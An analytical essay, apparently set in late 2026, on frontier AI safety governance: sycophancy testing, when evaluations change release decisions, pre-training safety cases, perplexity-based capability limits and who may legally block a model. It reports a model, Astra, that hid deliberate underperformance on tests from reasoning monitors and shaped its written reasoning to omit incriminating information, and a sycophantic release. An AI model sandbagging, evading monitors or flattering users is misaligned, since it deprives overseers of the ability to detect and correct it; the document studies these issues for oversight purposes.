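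OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight. People tend to like flattery, so users would probably have approved of the update whether or not it was sycophantic, which made their approval weak evidence either way. The testers' unease was stronger evidence. Suppose each of five testers has a 10% chance of finding a sound model odd and a 50% chance of noticing a real problem. If they form their opinions separately, three or more will complain about a sound model less than 1% of the time and about a flawed one half the time. If OpenAI had thought there was a 5% chance of a problem, three or more complaints should have raised that to about 75%.

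A vague complaint is easy to overrule because it has no score or threshold. OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to test for sycophancy before future launches. For Astra, the company added an alignment evaluation before internal use, and a bad result should block the model unless someone overrides it.

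### Results without consequences

A test result can arrive too late to change a decision. The test in the earlier worked example was useful because an alarm would stop the release. Suppose the same alarm comes after release, when half the harm has already happened and withdrawing the model causes a loss of 25 instead of 15. The chance of a flaw is still 47%, but the remaining expected loss from keeping the model in place is only about 23.5. That is less than the loss from withdrawal, so the developer keeps the model in place and the test has no value for that release.

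Other results arrive on time but don't require any action. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI found that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could also hide from the monitors that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. The 2025 framework places deliberately doing badly on tests in a research category. OpenAI studies the abilities in this category but has not set High or Critical levels for them, so the findings did not trigger a requirement.

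OpenAI had a case for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the evidence that monitoring had weakened came from tests in which Astra was told to evade the monitors. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that hides its reasoning better should also receive fewer flags, because the monitors read that reasoning. OpenAI's other tests, which examine Astra's actions, better support the claim that it is safer. Setting a threshold in advance would have required OpenAI to state how much loss of monitoring it would accept.

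Companies can also change a threshold before it requires them to act. Anthropic removed its promise to pause while competitors were close behind. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to its other policies. Some revisions make the rules stricter, and OpenAI's planned changes would add requirements during training. A company that changes a rule could apply the old one to its current models and publish the result, so that readers could see whether the old rule was about to restrict what it could do.

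### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier training. Developers usually make such arguments just before release, when they have a finished model to test. During training the model is still changing, so the developer has to use evidence from the current stage to argue that the next one will be safe.

Such a case might include the claims that the training tasks don't reward deception, that monitors would detect deception if it appeared, and that the model can't get out of the training environment. To support these claims, engineers would audit the tasks, run the monitors on models trained to deceive, and attack the environment themselves. OpenAI followed the same logic in August when it put its largest run on hold while it studied smaller ones. But evidence from a small run may not apply to a larger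 one, which can produce abilities that the small one didn't.

The developer can save chip time by continuing to train during reviews. Suppose a run needs a two-day review every 20 days. Stopping for each review loses two days of training. If the developer instead keeps training and goes back to the saved copy only when a review fails, a 5% chance of failure makes the average loss 0.1 days per review. But a dangerous model would keep running for those two days, so continuing makes sense only if the containment is strong enough to work even when the developer is wrong about the model's intentions.

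A safety case can be persuasive without being correct, especially when the people writing it want the training run to continue. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for developers to agree on standards for red-teaming safety cases before a model's first use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The red team would look for ways each claim in the safety case could be false. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, which involves four claims about subversion, is close to this kind of review.

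### A shared limit on capability

Pachocki also proposed that all frontier developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would exceed until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One measure of that level would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given the text before it)

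N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it gave the right token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4's score of about 0.91 corresponds to 40%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

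Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame stresses that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants. He says developers would have to meet certain conditions before exceeding the limit, such as finding a replacement for today's monitoring of written reasoning. He sees this as urgent because he thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

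An advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it before they know what a model can do. It is also hard to game by deliberately failing a test, because training produces the measurement as a by-product. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits. However, it misses everything that happens after pretraining. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and reasoning training had made it far more capable. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved compute for reinforcement learning.

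Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Dividing a score by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token converts it to bits per byte, which is comparable across companies if they use the same text. For example, a model that scores 0.76 with four bytes per token uses 0.27 bits per byte. A model that scores 0.60 with three bytes per token uses 0.29, so this second model predicts the text less well despite its lower score.

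The companies would still need a common test. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it can't share with every competitor. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the test and both companies use the same tokens. An independent body could keep a secret set of text and test every company's models on it.

Altman backed the proposal, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Under their plan, a company would have to show that it had controlled the risks at one level before moving to the next. The plan has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches points out. Until developers agree on a threshold and a test for passing it, any of them can support the idea without changing a training run.

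### Who may block a model

Amodei proposes a law under which a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that he prefers this to limiting how much compute companies may use for capabilities. His main argument is that only a law can bind every company. In each of the 2026 cases, the company hurt by the delay also decided when to end it, which supports him in one respect.

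OpenAI's position is less specific. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government evaluations before deployment and supports combining collective action by developers with government measures that change their incentives. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman's November statement explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

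Critics say the largest companies serve their own interests when they help write a law. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, who argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei plans to align AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who would control the kill switch.

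A leaked draft bill gave these critics further grounds for criticism. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been promoting a bill in Congress under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part, and Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law.

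Requiring a judge's approval partly answers Le Pogam's worry about unaccountable officials, but the draft could hardly ever stop a training run because it required showing an imminent risk, which nobody can do for a model that doesn't exist yet. A law could instead let the agency impose a short hold on its own authority and require a court to approve anything longer. Amodei's rules would exempt newcomers until they neared the frontier, but they would then face the full cost of testing with far less money than Anthropic. Public funding for the tests would reduce Anthropic's advantage.

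The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because, he says, capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public. A rule that benefits Anthropic could also be good for everyone else. The company's motives are a reason to read a bill's details closely, but they don't settle whether an agency should have the power to block a model.

Others think the proposals don't go nearly far enough. Zvi doubts that tests and audits would constrain developers, and notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely but doesn't explain how the company would find out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing towards a self-improving superintelligence. These critics think that delaying a training run by six weeks would change little if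 the company then went ahead with the same run.

Google has not joined the slowdown. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. President Trump has also been sceptical of slowing down. Opponents of a slowdown can point to the medical and scientific benefits it would delay, and to Chinese developers, who are usually six to 12 months behind. Amodei accepts both points as reasons not to stop altogether, but thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

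An agency with the power to block models would also need its own testers and access to the developer's internal records. If it had to rely on the developer's risk report, it would miss whatever the report left out, as the executives do, and it would know less than they do about how the tests had gone.
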